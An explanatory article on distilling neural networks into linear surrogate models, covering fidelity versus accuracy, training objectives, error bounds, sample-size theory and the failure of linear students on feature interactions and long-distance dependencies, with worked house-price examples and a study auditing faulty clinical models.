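# Distilling a neural network into a small interpretable linear model: when it works and why it fails on long-distance dependencies

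## What does it mean to distil a neural network into a linear model?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a patient's record or a sentence, into an output, such as a risk score or the next word, by passing numbers through layers of simple calculations. Training sets the network's parameters, which are the strengths of the connections between these calculations. A large network has millions or billions of them. Knowledge distillation means training a second, simpler model to reproduce what the network does. The network is called the teacher, and the simpler model is called the student, or surrogate. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, or from features taken from the teacher, instead of from the correct answers alone.

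Most students are smaller neural networks. A linear student instead computes a constant plus a weighted sum of features, and applies at most one fixed function (the link function) to the total. It is attractive because a person can check it by hand. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that in linear regression it is easy to characterise how the output depends on the model's structure and its data. In a language model with billions of parameters, that dependence can be too complex for a person to follow.

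### A house price, worked by hand

Suppose that an estate agency has trained a large network on past sales, and that an analyst wants to know how the network values houses. She takes several thousand houses, records the network's estimate for each, and fits a linear model to those estimates. With invented numbers, the result might be:

price = 40,000 + 2,000 × floor area (m²) − 1,000 × age (years) + 15,000 if the house has a garden

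Floor area, age and garden are the features, and the multipliers are the weights, or coefficients. If the other features stay the same, each extra square metre adds 2,000 to the estimate and each extra year of age subtracts 1,000. A twenty-year-old house of 100 m² with a garden comes to 235,000, and it is easy to see where each part of the sum comes from. A linear model of clinical risk works the same way, except that a link function (usually the logistic function) converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1, so each weight shifts the log-odds rather than the probability directly.

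Suppose the teacher network valued this same house at 240,000 and the house then sold for 228,000. The student's estimate of 235,000 was 5,000 away from the teacher's and 7,000 away from the sale price. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs, while accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true answers. On this house, the student was not perfectly faithful to the teacher, but it was more accurate, since the teacher missed the sale price by 12,000.

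For numerical outputs, the usual measure of fidelity is R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between student and teacher outputs to the variance of the teacher's outputs. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the student does no better than always predicting the teacher's average. An R² value is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it covers. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, calculated it for a linear surrogate of a network that predicts house prices in California. It was about 0.65 for homes in the middle 80 per cent of the income distribution, where the training data came from, and 0.29 for the poorest tenth.

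Suppose the network adds 25,000 for a garden in a town but only 5,000 for one in a village. The student has a single garden weight, and in evenly mixed data its best value is 15,000, which is too low for towns and too high for villages. Adding a feature for "town" would not fix this, because it would shift the price of every town house by the same amount and leave the garden weight at 15,000. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Its order is the number of features involved, here two.

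An additive model is somewhat more flexible than a linear one. It sums one function per feature, and each function may be curved, so age could lower a house's price for the first fifty years and raise it afterwards. A garden would still add the same amount wherever the house is. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) distils networks into additive students. It describes how the single-feature curves capture the best additive approximation of the teacher's interactions between features but cannot represent the rest. Adding terms for pairs or triples of features lets the student fit better but makes it harder to read.

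All of these formulas are global surrogates, meaning that one student covers all inputs. A local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of a single input. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) distinguishes fitting a surrogate around a given example from fitting it directly to the teacher with all the training data. LIME, a widely used local method, makes many altered copies of one input and fits a weighted linear model to the teacher's responses. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to energy systems and measures each explanation's fidelity by its R² on the altered copies. The local fits were good for networks that detect faults and more variable for a network that predicts energy use, especially near the boundaries between building types. Local surrogates are usually closer to the teacher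 on the individual case, as Tan and colleagues concede, but a reader has to examine many of them to learn how the teacher behaves in general.

### Linear in what?

"Linear" describes how a model combines its features but doesn't specify what the features are, which causes much of the confusion about linear surrogates.

A model may be linear in the raw inputs, the numbers that the teacher receives. This is ideal for the house example, where the raw inputs already have names, but much less useful for images. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 raw inputs, and the weight on the redness of one pixel tells a reader almost nothing, because an object such as a cat may appear anywhere in the picture.

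A person can also make the features by hand. For text, the standard choice is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. If "not good" has its own weight, the model no longer has to score the phrase by adding separate weights for "not" and "good". The drawback is the number of possible n-grams. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* that a modest vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion three-token runs. One collection of tweets in their experiments contained about 200,000 different three-token runs, and 89 per cent of them appeared only once.

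A student with a weight for each of those runs is linear, and a reader can look up any of its weights. But it lacks parsimony, which means having few enough non-zero terms for a person to read them all. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list few features and few interactions among the properties of a model that people can inspect and audit. A linear model has no interactions between its features, but someone has to limit the number of features deliberately.

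A linear model can also use features taken from the teacher. While a network processes an input, it computes many internal values, and a weighted sum of these can express things that no weighted sum of the raw inputs could. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) formalises this as the linear representation property. Let φ(x) be the list of internal values that the network computes on input x. The property holds for a high-level feature g if there is a fixed list of weights w, of bounded size, such that w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x. Boix-Adserà cites many experiments that support the hypothesis that trained networks have this property for important features.

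This is the most powerful of the three arrangements and the easiest to misread. The arithmetic is as simple as in the house price example, but people can understand the model only if its features can be named. A term like "0.8 times internal value 412" is easy to compute, but it explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what value 412 represents.

Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the n-gram as the unit. They pass each n-gram separately through a language model, add up the resulting lists of internal values, and fit one set of weights to the total. Because every step after the language model is a sum, each n-gram's contribution reduces to a single number, and the student is a dictionary of phrases and their weights. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a comparable method for signals. It uses a trained network to shape wavelets,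 which are short wave-like patterns used to decompose a signal, and a penalty favours representations with few active coefficients. A specialist can at least plot such a pattern and judge whether it corresponds to anything.

### From extracted trees to soft targets

The practice predates the term "distillation". In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. TREPAN gives the network real and artificial examples, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a tree that reproduces those classes. Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of data in the lower branches, which few training examples reach, but TREPAN can generate as many examples as it needs and have the network label them.

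In one test, Craven and Shavlik used a heart-disease data set with 303 examples and 13 features. The network classified 84.5 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with 81.8 per cent for the tree extracted from it and 71.0 per cent for a conventional tree trained on the true diagnoses. The extracted tree's fidelity, measured as its rate of agreement with the network, was 94.1 per cent. Training on the network's predictions apparently helped the tree capture something that the conventional method could not find from the labels alone. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes so that people could understand them.

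Ten years later, *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) addressed a different need. The best predictors were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too large and slow for a hearing aid or a handheld computer. The paper's method was to run unlabelled data through the ensemble, collect its scores, and train one small network on them. According to *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014), these small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate.

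Ba and Caruana, whose paper first circulated in 2013, used the same procedure to study the effect of depth. On a speech-recognition benchmark, a network with a single non-linear hidden layer of about 8,000 units had an error rate of 23.1 per cent when they trained it on the labels. When they trained a network of that size to mimic the combined scores of nine deep networks, the error fell to 21.6 per cent, slightly better than a three-layer network with about as many parameters. The nine deep networks combined had an error rate of 18.5 per cent, so much of their advantage did not carry over to the shallow network.

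Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained the student on soft targets, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. Soft targets include this information, while a label giving only the correct answer omits it. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 with soft targets, while its teacher made 67. Here too, the aim was a model that needs little compute when deployed.

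### Small is not the same as readable

Some researchers continued to pursue explanation, and in 2018 Tan and colleagues wrote that they used distillation "for a different purpose" than compression, for which others had proposed it. Boix-Adserà likewise separates work that replaces large models with models that need less computation from work that studies a black box through the closest model in a more transparent class. The two share little beyond a training procedure. Compression succeeds if the student saves memory and time without losing much accuracy. Interpretability also requires that a person can follow how the student reaches its output, and a small network does not make this possible. Ba and Caruana's shallow speech networks, for example, still had between 12 and 180 million parameters.

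DistilGPT-2 is a student with half the layers of the language model GPT-2 and about 82 million parameters. To find out which of the teacher's skills it had kept, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, had to study the student the way researchers study the teacher, by replacing internal values one component at a time and tracing the effect on the output. One test used texts such as "Anna and Tom went to the market. Tom gave a basket to", where the right continuation is Anna. GPT-2 ranked the right name higher in 94.8 per cent of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2 per cent, which is below chance. In another test, where the end year of an event must be later than its start year, the student did almost as well as the teacher (87.3 against 94.0 per cent). Faumi and Sumanathilaka suspect that in the names test the student favours whichever name occurs more often, but they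 did not test this. If the student were a linear model with a feature for repeated names, they could check by reading that feature's weight.

Even a readable student model describes only how the teacher's outputs vary with its inputs. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) cautions that such a model gives no deep insight into the teacher's internal representation of the data.

The two-names test also involves a long-distance dependency, meaning that the right output depends on an element far away in the input, usually in combination with a nearer one. Here, the answer "Anna" depends on both the first sentence and the "Tom" that opens the second. This distance is short compared with those in a contract or a medical history. DistilGPT-2's failure shows that a student can lose this kind of skill and still produce fluent text, but it doesn't directly prove anything about linear students, because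 DistilGPT-2 is not a linear model.

A closed domain is a task with a fixed input format, a limited set of nameable features and a stable range of inputs. The heart-disease table is a closed domain, unlike open conversation. Two claims about linear students depend on this distinction. The first is that distillation into a linear model is feasible in closed domains, where a student short enough to read can keep most of the teacher's accuracy. Craven and Shavlik's result supports this claim but does not prove it, since a decision tree can represent interactions and a linear model cannot unless someone supplies them as features. The second claim is that the linear student loses accuracy on inputs with complex long-distance dependencies. The example of the garden in the town shows the same problem on a small scale, with two features in one table. In a long text, the two elements may be pages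 apart, and nobody has listed the pairs that matter.

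## How is the linear student trained, and what can the teacher add?

The first step in training a linear student is to collect inputs. They need no labels, because the teacher supplies an output for each, but they should resemble the inputs the student will be used on. When a linear model cannot match the teacher everywhere, least squares gives more weight to the kinds of input that are common in the training set.

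She then runs every input through the teacher and records the output. If the teacher is a classifier, she should keep the probabilities, not only the winning class. A large teacher that has already trained on these inputs may have partly memorised their labels, which would affect its outputs. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, avoid this by dividing the training data into parts and predicting each part with a copy of the teacher trained only on the others. This is rarely practical for a network that costs millions to train, so in that case she should use fresh inputs instead.

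Next she chooses the features. The student need not use the teacher's inputs. Craig and colleagues point out that a student that uses a handful of clinical measurements can be trained on the predictions of a teacher that reads images or text. Leaving a feature out changes what the remaining weights mean. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the formula, and the house price model from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose that houses with gardens are on average 10 m² larger than otherwise similar houses without gardens. If the analyst drops floor area, which had a weight of 2,000 per square metre, the garden weight rises by 10 × 2,000, from 15,000 to 35,000. Both models are correct least-squares fits, but the 35,000 includes the value of the extra floor area, so a reader would be wrong to take it as the value of a garden alone.

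Fitting the linear student is routine. A penalty on the size of the weights keeps the number of terms small. The modeler usually sets the penalty's strength by cross-validation, which means trying several strengths and keeping the one that predicts best on data left out of the fit. If she wants even fewer terms, she can raise the penalty further and accept some loss of accuracy.

Finally, she compares the student with the teacher on held-out inputs, and with the true answers where she has them. Fitting the same linear model directly to the labels is also worthwhile, because without this baseline she can't tell whether the teacher contributed anything. Craig and colleagues' method includes a check like this, and uses the ordinary linear model whenever the teacher does not outperform it in cross-validation.

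### One objective for labels and teacher

Let y be the true answer for an input x, f(x) the teacher's output and g(x) the student's. For numerical outputs, the student's weights w₁, w₂, … minimise

(1/2n) [ Σ (y − g(x))² + μ Σ (f(x) − g(x))² ] + λ [ α Σ |w| + ½(1 − α) Σ w² ]

where the sums in the first bracket run over the n training examples and those in the second over the weights. Craig and colleagues give the first bracket as the standard form of distillation for a linear student, and use the second as the penalty in their own variant.

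The term with y measures label error, as in any regression. The term with f measures teacher error, and μ sets how much it counts. At μ = 0 the teacher has no effect, and as μ grows the labels eventually stop mattering. The penalty has an absolute-value part and a squared part, and α sets the balance between them. The absolute-value part makes the model short because it pulls each weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is. A feature that improves the fit too little therefore gets a weight of exactly zero. The squared part pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights that a reader still has to interpret.

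Completing the square shows that minimizing label error and teacher error together is equivalent to ordinary regression on a blended target, (y + μf) / (1 + μ), so any regression program can fit the student. With μ = 2, the student's target for the house that the teacher valued at 240,000 and that sold for 228,000 is (228,000 + 480,000) / 3 = 236,000.

The choice of μ depends on how much the analyst trusts the teacher. Craig and colleagues start from the ratio of the linear model's cross-validated error to the teacher's. On a data set of car fuel economy, the linear model's error was 12.81 and the teacher's was 6.31, a ratio of 2.03.

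For classification, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding objective. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the correct class, replaces the squared label error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q) over the classes, replaces the squared teacher error. Here p is the teacher's probability for a class and q is the student's, and the divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. A setting called the temperature divides both models' scores before they become probabilities. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so classes to which the teacher assigns low probability have more influence on the student.

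### The ceiling of a fixed linear class

Write m(x) for the conditional mean, the average true answer among all cases with input x. For houses this is the average sale price of all houses with identical features. Individual sales scatter around it, and no function of x has a smaller mean squared error. Suppose that the teacher is as good as this, so that f = m. Then for every student g,

E(y − g)² = E(y − f)² + E(f − g)²

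where E is the average over the whole population. To see why, write y − g as (y − f) + (f − g) and square it. This produces the two terms on the right and a cross term, 2(y − f)(f − g). At any fixed input x, f − g is a fixed number, while y − f averages to zero because f is the mean of y at that input. The cross term therefore averages to zero at every input, and so over the population.

The term E(y − f)² is the noise in the labels, which is the same for every student. A student's error on the labels is therefore its distance from the teacher plus a constant, so the linear model closest to the teacher is also the best linear model of the labels. An analyst with unlimited labelled data would find that model without a teacher. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes the equivalent result that least squares gives the best linear approximation to both the outcome and its conditional mean.

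The derivation doesn't require g to be linear, so the same result holds for additive models or trees of a fixed size. It does assume squared error and the same population of inputs on both sides. The result also holds for cross-entropy at a temperature of 1, because cross-entropy is linear in the label, so averaging the loss over the labels at a given x is the same as using the true probability as the label. At other temperatures, the best student generally changes.

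In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) study generalised linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression. Their teacher uses all the features and their student uses only some of them. They prove that training on the teacher's predictions leads to the same student as training on the labels. They also cite experiments by Busbridge and others (2025) in which, given enough data, a student with a well-chosen teacher did no better than the same model trained on the labels.

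### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of four kinds of house, in a village or a town and with or without a garden. With prices in thousands, houses without a garden average 200 in a village and 240 in a town. A garden adds 5 in a village and 25 in a town. Each house sells for 10 above or 10 below the average for its kind, with equal probability, and the teacher predicts these averages exactly. The student has a constant and one weight each for "town" and "garden", which are 1 if true and 0 otherwise. Fitting it by least squares gives 195 + 50 × town + 15 × garden.

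| House | Teacher (average price) | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village, no garden | 200 | 195 | 5 |
| Village, garden | 205 | 210 | −5 |
| Town, no garden | 240 | 245 | −5 |
| Town, garden | 265 | 260 | 5 |

The teacher's mean squared error on sale prices is 10² = 100, and the student's mean squared distance from the teacher is 5² = 25. The student's mean squared error on sale prices should be the sum, 125, and a direct calculation confirms this. Village houses without a garden sell for 190 or 210 and the student predicts 195, so the errors are 5 and 15, and the mean squared error is (25 + 225) / 2 = 125. The other three kinds of house give the same figure.

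Another analyst might prefer 200 + 50 × town + 5 × garden, which is exactly right for villages. Its distance from the teacher is 50, and its error on sale prices is 150. The lowest error on sale prices that a model with three weights can reach is 125, however many houses either analyst sends to the teacher.

### What a wrong teacher costs

Real teachers miss the conditional mean. A geometric picture shows how much of their error reaches the student. Treat each function of x as a point, and the mean squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between their points. All the linear models on a fixed list of features form a flat plane. The best linear approximation to a function is the foot of the perpendicular from its point to the plane, its projection. Write Pf for the projection of the teacher, which is the student that unlimited distillation produces, and Pm for the projection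 of the conditional mean, which is the best linear model. Then

E(y − Pf)² − E(y − Pm)² = E(Pf − Pm)² ≤ E(f − m)²

For the equality, label noise adds the same amount to both errors on the left, so it cancels. This leaves the squared distance from m to Pf minus the squared distance from m to Pm. The line from m to Pm meets the plane at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem this difference equals the squared distance between Pf and Pm. The inequality holds because projecting f and m onto the plane cannot increase the distance between them. So the student's extra error over the best linear model is at most the teacher's squared distance from the conditional mean.

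It can be much less, depending on the kind of mistake. Suppose the teacher overvalues every garden by 8. Its squared distance from the conditional mean is 64 / 2 = 32, because half the houses have gardens. This mistake has the form of a linear term, so the student copies all of it. Its garden weight becomes 23 and its error rises from 125 to 157. Suppose instead that the teacher exaggerates the interaction and values the four kinds of house at 208, 197, 232 and 273. This teacher is worse, with a squared distance of 64 and an error on sale prices of 164. But its average garden effect is still 15 and its average town effect still 50, so the student is unchanged by the mistake. The student's error is still 125, which is lower than the teacher's.

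Keeping some weight on the labels reduces the damage from the teacher's mistakes. Only the fraction μ/(1 + μ) of a mistake enters the blended target, so the student's extra error is multiplied by the square of that fraction, which is 4/9 at μ = 2. With unlimited labels, the best μ would be zero.

The bound assumes a fixed list of features and no penalty. When the fitting procedure also selects the features, a small teacher error can change which of two nearly equal candidates it selects, so a looser guarantee applies. By the triangle inequality, the student's root-mean-square distance from the conditional mean exceeds the smallest possible student distance by at most twice the teacher's distance.

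### Less noisy targets

In practice, labels are limited, and an ordinary linear model trained on few of them may perform well below the best a linear model can do. In the house example, the best linear model has a mean squared error of 125 against sale prices and 25 against the perfect teacher's valuations. An analyst who trains on the valuations therefore needs about a fifth as many houses to estimate the weights with the same precision. Xie and colleagues prove this more generally for their models. The teacher removes the label's variance from each training step, so the gain is large when labels are noisy and close to zero when the input nearly determines the label.

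Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, analyse a case in which the gain is extreme. They assume two classes, a teacher that is itself a linear classifier with weight vector w*, and a linear student with d weights. The student starts with all its weights at zero and is trained on the teacher's probabilities by gradient descent, in very small steps, until it converges. Then d training inputs are enough for the student to recover w* exactly, because each probability, converted to log-odds, gives a linear equation in the unknown weights, and d independent equations determine d unknowns. A class label shows only which side of the teacher's boundary an input lies on, so many weight vectors remain compatible with it.

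With n inputs and n smaller than d, many weight vectors reproduce the teacher's probabilities perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest of them, which is the projection of w* onto the space that the training inputs span. Phuong and Lampert prove that every additional input then either turns the student's weight vector closer to the teacher's or leaves the angle unchanged, and they derive a bound. Let p(θ) be the share of inputs whose direction makes an angle of at least θ with w* or its opposite. For any β between 0 and 90 degrees, the expected rate of disagreement with the teacher is at most

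p(β) + p(90° − β)ⁿ

Here p(β) is the probability that an input lies near the teacher's boundary, where inputs are hard for any student. The other term is the probability that none of the n training inputs is closely aligned with w*, since one such input is enough for the student to get the easy cases right. If the classes are well separated and no inputs lie near the boundary, only the second term is left. In that case, with p(90° − β) = 0.8, twenty training inputs would reduce the expected disagreement to about 1 per cent, even if the student had a thousand weights.

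Starting at zero matters for this result. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones with 100 training images, Phuong and Lampert compared students that all fitted the teacher's outputs perfectly. The students further from the gradient-descent solution disagreed with the teacher more often on new images.

The analysis's most limiting assumption is that the teacher is linear, which means the student can represent it exactly. Fang and colleagues caution that results from such a structured setting do not carry over directly to other kinds of model. If the teacher is a deep network with feature interactions, a student with d weights can still match it on d inputs but be badly wrong on the next one.

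Xie and colleagues find that when teacher and student are both generalised linear models, and the teacher has fitted all the features to the student's own training examples, the student arrives at the same weights with or without the teacher. The teacher's remaining errors are uncorrelated with every feature the student uses, so the student can learn nothing from them. The teacher only speeds up step-by-step training. In tests on images of clothing, logistic-regression students with 100, 300 or 500 features all converged in fewer steps when a teacher supplied the targets. Standard software for small regressions already solves for the weights to full precision, so its users would gain nothing. To improve the final weights of such a student, the teacher needs information from outside the student's data, such as what it has learned from other data.

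Menon and others (2021), as summarised by Fang and colleagues, argue that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the most accurate teacher. If a network reports 99 per cent confidence where 70 would be correct, its student gets targets almost as coarse as plain labels, even if the network is usually right. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) supports this with experiments in which teachers closer to the true class probabilities produced more accurate students. It recommends Bayesian deep learning models, which treat a network's weights as uncertain rather than fixed and give better calibrated probabilities.

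### Labels for inputs that have none

In many fields, inputs are much easier to collect than labels. A hospital may hold electronic records for a whole region, while doctors have confirmed the diagnosis for only a few hundred patients. Chakrabortty and Cai (2017), in *Efficient and Adaptive Linear Regression in Semi-Supervised Settings*, address this situation with what amounts to distillation. They train a flexible model on the labelled cases, use it to fill in the missing outcomes, and fit a linear model to the completed data.

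They find that unlabelled inputs help only if the true relationship is not linear. If it is linear, the same weights are best wherever the inputs lie, so knowing more about the inputs adds nothing. Otherwise, the best linear compromise depends on how common each kind of input is, which unlabelled data can show. In the house example, the best garden weight is 10 instead of 15 in a region with three village houses for every town house. *Semi-supervised linear regression* (2023) adds that, for methods of this kind, the gain is larger the further the true relationship is from linear. A linear student therefore benefits most from unlabelled inputs when it is least suited to the task, and a non-linear model would then predict better.

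Chakrabortty and Cai's flexible model learns from the same few labels as the linear one. A teacher trained on a much larger collection elsewhere is not limited to those labels, so it can help even when the relationship is linear. In both cases, inaccurate filled-in outcomes bias the linear fit, as the projection argument implies. Chakrabortty and Cai guard against this bias by combining that fit with an ordinary regression on the labelled cases alone.

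### How many inputs are enough?

Boix-Adserà frames this question in general terms as PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The distillation algorithm receives a teacher f from a source class, including its internal weights, and n random inputs from an unknown distribution. It must return a student g from a target class that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. It must do this with probability at least 1 − δ for every teacher in the source class and every input distribution. In PAC-learning, an older notion, the algorithm receives only the n inputs and their labels. Distillation is never harder than PAC-learning, because an algorithm that has the teacher can compute those labels itself.

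Boix-Adserà calls a source class perfectly distillable if some algorithm, given enough inputs, can keep the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however small ε and δ are. If the possible inputs can also be listed one after another, log(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough, no matter how complex the teacher or the student is. For at most 1 per cent disagreement with 95 per cent probability, that is 300 inputs.

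The proof uses a growing series of finite sets that together contain every possible input. Perfect distillability implies that each set has a student that agrees with the teacher on every input in it. The algorithm draws n random inputs, finds the smallest set that contains them all, and returns that set's student. This student can disagree with the teacher on more than a fraction ε of the population only if more than that fraction lies outside the set. The probability that n random inputs all miss such a region is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most δ for the stated n.

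The condition is very demanding for a linear student. Boix-Adserà shows that when the number of possible inputs is finite, a source class is perfectly distillable only if the target class already contains every teacher in it. The bound of 300 inputs therefore applies only to networks that compute a linear rule, even if they do so indirectly. It would not cover a network that flags a house if it has a garden or stands in a town, but not both. If the four kinds of house are equally common, a linear rule on those two features can match the network on at most three of them, so the student disagrees with it on at least 25 per cent of houses, however many inputs it is trained on.

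A more modest aim, which Boix-Adserà calls agnostic distillation, is to come within ε of the best student in the class. He constructs a case with 2m possible inputs in which any algorithm needs at least m/(20,000 ε²) samples, or m/2 at ε = 0.01. The student class in that case is artificial, and linear classifiers need far fewer samples. By standard learning theory, a number of inputs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for d features. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) draws the same contrast for the number of unlabelled inputs needed, which grows as 1/ε if the student class nearly contains the teacher and as 1/ε² in an analysis that allows for a mismatch. Halving the permitted error therefore doubles the data in the first case and quadruples it in the second, where more data still can't bring the error below that of the best student. Boix-Adserà's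 bounds apply to classification, and he leaves numerical outputs to future work.

### Better features

The analyst can raise the ceiling only by changing the features. In the house example, adding a feature that equals 1 for town houses with a garden lets the student match the teacher exactly and reduces the student's error on sale prices from 125 to 100. The analyst could have added this feature without a teacher if she had known which one to add.

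A teacher network can help the person building the linear student find the combination of features she needs. The teacher's internal values may already include that combination, and the student can use them as features. Even without those values, she can change one feature of an input and check whether the teacher's output changes, which gives her information that no data set provides.

Boix-Adserà shows the value of such queries using networks that have learned a rule that depends on only k of d yes-or-no features. Computer scientists conjecture that finding such a rule from noisy examples takes on the order of dᵏ operations, which is a billion for three relevant features among a thousand. If a trained network can be queried, a known algorithm finds the relevant features with a number of evaluations that grows only as k log d. It then records the network's output for each combination of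 their values in a table. The table has 2ᵏ rows, which is 8 for three relevant features and more than a million for twenty.

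## If the student agrees with the teacher, is it accurate, and does it explain the teacher?

A linear student can match its teacher closely and still predict the true answers badly. It can also match the teacher by using features that the teacher ignores. An analyst therefore has to check the student's fidelity to the teacher, its accuracy against the true answers, and whether its weights describe how the teacher reaches its outputs. According to Eshbaugh, researchers commonly judge surrogates by fidelity alone.

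### The linearity score

Eshbaugh's linearity score is the fidelity, measured by R², of the linear student that matches the network with the lowest mean squared error. A score of 1 means that the network computes a linear function of its inputs, even if the relationship in its training data is not linear. For each of three data sets, Eshbaugh trained a small network and a linear model on the true answers, and a linear student on the network's outputs.

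In the first task, which was artificial, the network learned y = x sin x, with a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. It reached an R² of 0.98 on the true values. Its linearity score was −0.01, and both linear models had an R² of about −0.01 on the true values. R² can fall slightly below zero on inputs outside the fitted sample. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. An additive student could follow the curve almost perfectly, so a score near zero does not prove that features interact.

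The second task was to predict medical insurance costs. The network's R² on the true costs was 0.87, and the linear model trained on those costs reached 0.78. The linear student had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² on the true costs was 0.67, so training on the teacher's predictions appears to have made the linear model less accurate. Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network's advantage lies in the parts of its function that a linear student cannot represent.

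That explains why the student is less accurate than the network, but not why it is less accurate than the directly trained linear model. We can test the figures with the error identity from the previous section. With the variance of the true costs set to 1, a network that equalled the conditional mean would have outputs with a variance of 0.87. The student would miss 8 per cent of that, or 0.07, so its R² on the true costs would be 0.87 − 0.07 = 0.80. This is close to the directly trained model's 0.78 but far from the student's actual 0.67.

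The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 comes either from network errors that the student copied or from some detail of the fitting. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same sample, the gap would mean that 0.11 of the network's 0.13 share of unexplained variance was a linear function of the inputs. A simple linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Such an easy improvement rarely remains after training, so a fitting detail, such as different training and test samples, is the likelier cause. The study is small, has a single author and gives no error margins for the insurance figures, so it would need replication before a loss of that size could be considered typical.

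The third experiment, on California house prices, is more persuasive. On the middle-income homes used to train both models, the student's root-mean-square error on true prices was 0.199 price units higher than the network's. Among the richest tenth, which neither model had trained on, fidelity was almost the same, but the student's error was 0.086 lower than the network's, apparently because the linear student extrapolated better.

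In the poorest tenth, where fidelity was much lower, the student's disadvantage shrank to 0.128. An analyst who used fidelity to guess where the student fell furthest behind the network would have picked the wrong group. Some of the drop in fidelity may come from how R² is calculated. The network's estimates probably vary less among the poorest homes, and dividing by a smaller variance lowers R² even if the student's errors are no larger.

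Results are mixed on whether neural-network students that agree more with their teachers are also more accurate. In one image-recognition test in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a larger set of distillation images raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its test accuracy. In another test, accuracy rose slightly along with agreement. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between agreement and performance, while *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds a strong one on small data sets. A plausible reason is that a student much weaker than its teacher gains by imitating it more closely, whereas a student of similar quality may just as easily pick up the teacher's mistakes.

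### Rare behaviour disappears in an average

Suppose a hospital's network flags patients for urgent review. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have kidney disease and take a certain drug. They all need review, but a fault makes the network flag none of them. The student flags all 100 and agrees with the network about everyone else, so its fidelity is 99 per cent, but it doesn't reproduce the fault. A reviewer who reads the student's weights will find a sensible model and have no reason to suspect the network.

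If the drug becomes popular and such patients grow to 10 per cent of admissions, agreement falls to 90 per cent although neither model has changed. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves more generally that a modest shift of the population towards a rare region where the explanation is wrong is enough to expose its hidden error.

R² is no more sensitive. Suppose a fault in the network lowers the log-odds of death by 1.0 for 6 per cent of patients, and the only change in the student is a slightly lower constant. The resulting mean squared difference is 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056. If the network's log-odds have a variance of 2, R² falls by less than 0.03.

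Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted faults of this kind in real clinical models. They trained eight models on patients from an international stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated risk for a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a risk factor, and one had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay. A nearly additive surrogate with 42 terms had a mean R² of 0.959 across all 32 models, with a minimum of 0.904, so a high R² did not indicate that a model was free of faults.

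One planted fault reversed the effect of being unconscious. It changed the predictions for only 1 per cent of patients, but by 3.85 log-odds on average, or about a 47-fold change in the odds. A linear student with a feature for unconsciousness could reveal this fault as a weight with the wrong sign. The subgroup faults depended on two or three conditions at once, and a student without a feature for that combination has no weight that could show them.

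Searching for faults directly worked better than reading a score. A script that queried each model for the three kinds of fault found all 24, though its writers knew what to look for. Like the script, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, and it found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. Of the reports that Liu and Yang could check, 15 per cent described something they did not find in the model. Astra's own surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, higher than that of the 42-term surrogate, but they used a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not take in such a formula at a glance.

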